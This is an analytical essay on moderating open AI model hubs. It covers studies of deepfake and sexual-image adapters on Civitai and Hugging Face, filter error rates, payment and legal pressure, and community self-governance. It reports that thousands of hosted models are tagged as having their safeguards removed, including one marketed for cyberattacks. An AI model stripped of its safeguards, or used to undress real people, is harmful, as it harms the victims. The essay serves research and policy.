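In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 "bounties", or paid requests for a model or picture, that users posted on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. Almost half were for adult content, and 323 were for a model or picture of a real person, who was a woman in 289 cases. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. Successful adult requests paid about $6 on average.

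Civitai put a notice on some bounties (user requests) for real people, saying that only images suitable for work were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the bounties that were not openly sexual but on only 58% (14 of 24) of those that were. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some on the site when they wrote up their results.

Kamachee and colleagues counted search results to study video generators. Alibaba's Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the hits for explicit video models on Civitai and an archive site, compared with 41% of the other hits. This suggests that a few open models supply much of the adult market, but the counts don't measure how much of that market is abusive. The researchers also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words such as "realistic", "young" and "undress" and found over 29,000 models. A model called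 "realistic girl" might depict nobody in particular, and the researchers accept that such a word in a model's name does not prove its purpose.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that a developer's choices affect how much a hub has to moderate. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. On Civitai, that version had 186 derivatives with adult tags, compared with 37,075 for the first version. The filtering may not explain the whole difference, because version 2 also had about one-eightieth as many derivatives without adult tags, based on the ratios in their paper. Some users avoided version 2 because of the filter, but others may have had different reasons.

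Wang and colleagues produced the widest count by searching eight hubs with 99 keywords and having GPT-5 classify the results. They found 23,947 harmful models up to May 2026, counting versions and copies separately. They called a purpose harmful if any of seven hubs restricted it. The largest category, with 17,499 models, was sexualised poses and camera angles, which only three of the seven hubs restrict, and 9,065 models involved copyright or trademark problems. The total is therefore a poor measure of abuse. Only 935 models openly offered the likeness of a real person, far fewer than the earlier studies found. Civitai's ban must explain part of the drop, but a keyword search would also miss adapters whose names don't reveal their purpose, such as "Test model".

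Bouchaud and Semenzin put plain image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week, logged the requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. This is the most direct evidence of intent in any of these studies, but it covers only one week. The researchers did not record who sent each request, so a few users who kept rewording theirs could account for many of them. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real.

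### Why most flags can be wrong

Automatic filters for models, like those for abusive accounts, are wrong about most of what they flag when violations are rare. Suppose a general-purpose hub has 2 million models and 0.5% of them break its rules. Its filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other models. The second column below applies the same filter to a smaller hub where 15% of the models break the rules, roughly the share of Civitai's adapters that depicted real people before the ban.

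| | General hub | Image-adapter hub |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Models that break the rules | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Violations the filter catches | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| Violations it misses | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless models it flags | 39,800 | 3,400 |
| All flags | 48,800 | 30,400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 89% |

If the general hub deleted everything the filter flagged, it would remove more than four harmless models for each violation. Reviewing the flags by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 8,100 hours, or a year's work for nearly five people, and new uploads would arrive in the meantime.

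Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the last few violations does. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless models instead of 2%, there would be about 13,000 flags, and 69% would be correct. If it caught 99% of violations but still wrongly flagged 2% of harmless models, only 20% of flags would be correct. The hub can also use the filter where violations are common, such as on new image adapters from accounts that have broken the rules before. Reviewers can start with the most downloaded files.

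Published accuracy figures need the same caution. Wang and colleagues checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement and found that 88% of its harmful labels were correct. But their keyword search had already filtered out so many other models that GPT-5 labelled 83% of the remainder harmful. Its harmful labels would be correct much less often on a random sample of everything on Hugging Face.

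Moderators can avoid being misled by a model's name by testing what the model does. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces that can digitally undress people. Testing whether a model can produce child abuse imagery, however, may be illegal. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes checking a model's internal numbers for signs of illegal training pictures without generating any images, but leaves controlled experiments for later work.

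### Payment companies and the law

Payment companies got Civitai to change its rules faster than its critics had. In May, Civitai announced a ban on content depicting real people, calling it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners." The site had until the end of the week to comply. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

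Pressure from payment companies works on a site that sells credits to its users. It has less effect on a free archive, or on Hugging Face, where deepfake adapters bring in little or no money. Payment companies have no duty to weigh an artist's interests against a victim's. The rules Civitai adopted under their pressure in April covered some content that is legal between consenting adults.

The main US law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2025, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*). Since 19 May 2026, platforms it covers have also had to have a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement (Traverse Legal,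 *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*).

The removal duty applies to images. If an adapter's page on a covered hub displays a fake nude picture, the woman in it can demand that the hub take the picture down. She would have a weaker case for removing the adapter itself, which can produce thousands more. An Arkansas law from April 2025 deals with the technology more directly by letting the state sue the provider or developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make deepfakes.

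In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on notices of illegal content. A 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, once the Council had adopted it. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it targets the companies that develop these systems and the people who misuse them. It is less clear how the ban applies to a hub that runs someone else's undressing tool on its own computers.

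The AI Forensics report quickly drew official attention. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. On 30 July, a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company what, if anything, it was doing to protect women and children from exploitation.

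### Can model communities govern themselves?

Open-source software projects often do without outside moderators. Regular contributors review each other's changes, argue about rules and exclude people who cause trouble. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) looked for similar communities on Hugging Face. They collected records of 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% had received any comments or proposed changes, and those averaged about three each.

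Most models went out of date quickly. Some groups of users moved from one model to the next, and a few stayed with the same model for a long time. Choksi and colleagues say this differs from software partly because of what people share. Programmers can read, discuss and improve a line of code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Developers also tend to publish a finished model and seldom update it. Without a lasting community around a model, there is nobody to set or enforce rules.

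An active community does not always help moderation. The people who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face to get around a ban divided up the work, wrote software and kept an index. Well-meaning users may also be unable to check a claim. In one case that Ghosh and colleagues describe, users questioned a request for pictures of a woman, and the man who had posted it replied that she was his wife. The users could not find out whether that was true or whether she had agreed.

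Communities can help by reporting malicious files and telling newcomers which uploaders to trust, but they are a poor substitute for moderators when the victims are outside the community.

### Displacement, over-blocking and the power of hubs

Supporters of removal accept that banned models turn up elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues argue that making them harder to find is still worthwhile, because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Someone looking for Civitai's deleted models first had to know about the archive site, and a curious teenager might not have known about it.

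No study has measured how many deepfakes people made before and after the ban. The nearest evidence concerns Civitai's April rules. A day after they came out, a large number of harmful models appeared on the archive site that Wang and colleagues studied, while new harmful uploads to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. That suggests the April rules led people to move old files but did not discourage new uploads. The May ban went further and removed tens of thousands of files, most of which 404 Media did not find on Hugging Face. The ban probably reduced abuse by casual users more than by determined ones.

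Broad bans also remove legitimate work. Civitai's ban on models of real people covers actors who want a model of their own face, as well as satire of politicians. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person, which would allow the actor's model but not the satirist's. A hub could make an exception for non-sexual models of powerful public figures, though users could still use those models to make sexual content.

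Security tools pose a similar problem. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Hugging Face removed one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Judging models by their advertised purpose lets novelists and security researchers keep using models that don't refuse requests. But it also gives attackers a reason to write bland descriptions, as the people who copied Civitai's models did.

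When a few hubs hold most of the models, their mistakes and preferences affect everyone. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model of Xi, saying it served political purposes and imitated someone without consent. Similar models of President Biden's voice stayed up. Developers can publish a model on their own websites instead, but far fewer people will find it there.

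Wang and colleagues want hubs to share the hashes of banned models, so that uploaders cannot simply move a banned file to another site. This would have stopped many of the copies on Hugging Face, but it would also spread one hub's mistakes to all the others. Hubs could limit the shared list to malicious code, child abuse material and sexual deepfake models that a victim has reported and a reviewer has checked. Each hub could then set its own rules on satire, legal adult content and security tools, so an uploader rejected by one hub could still try another.
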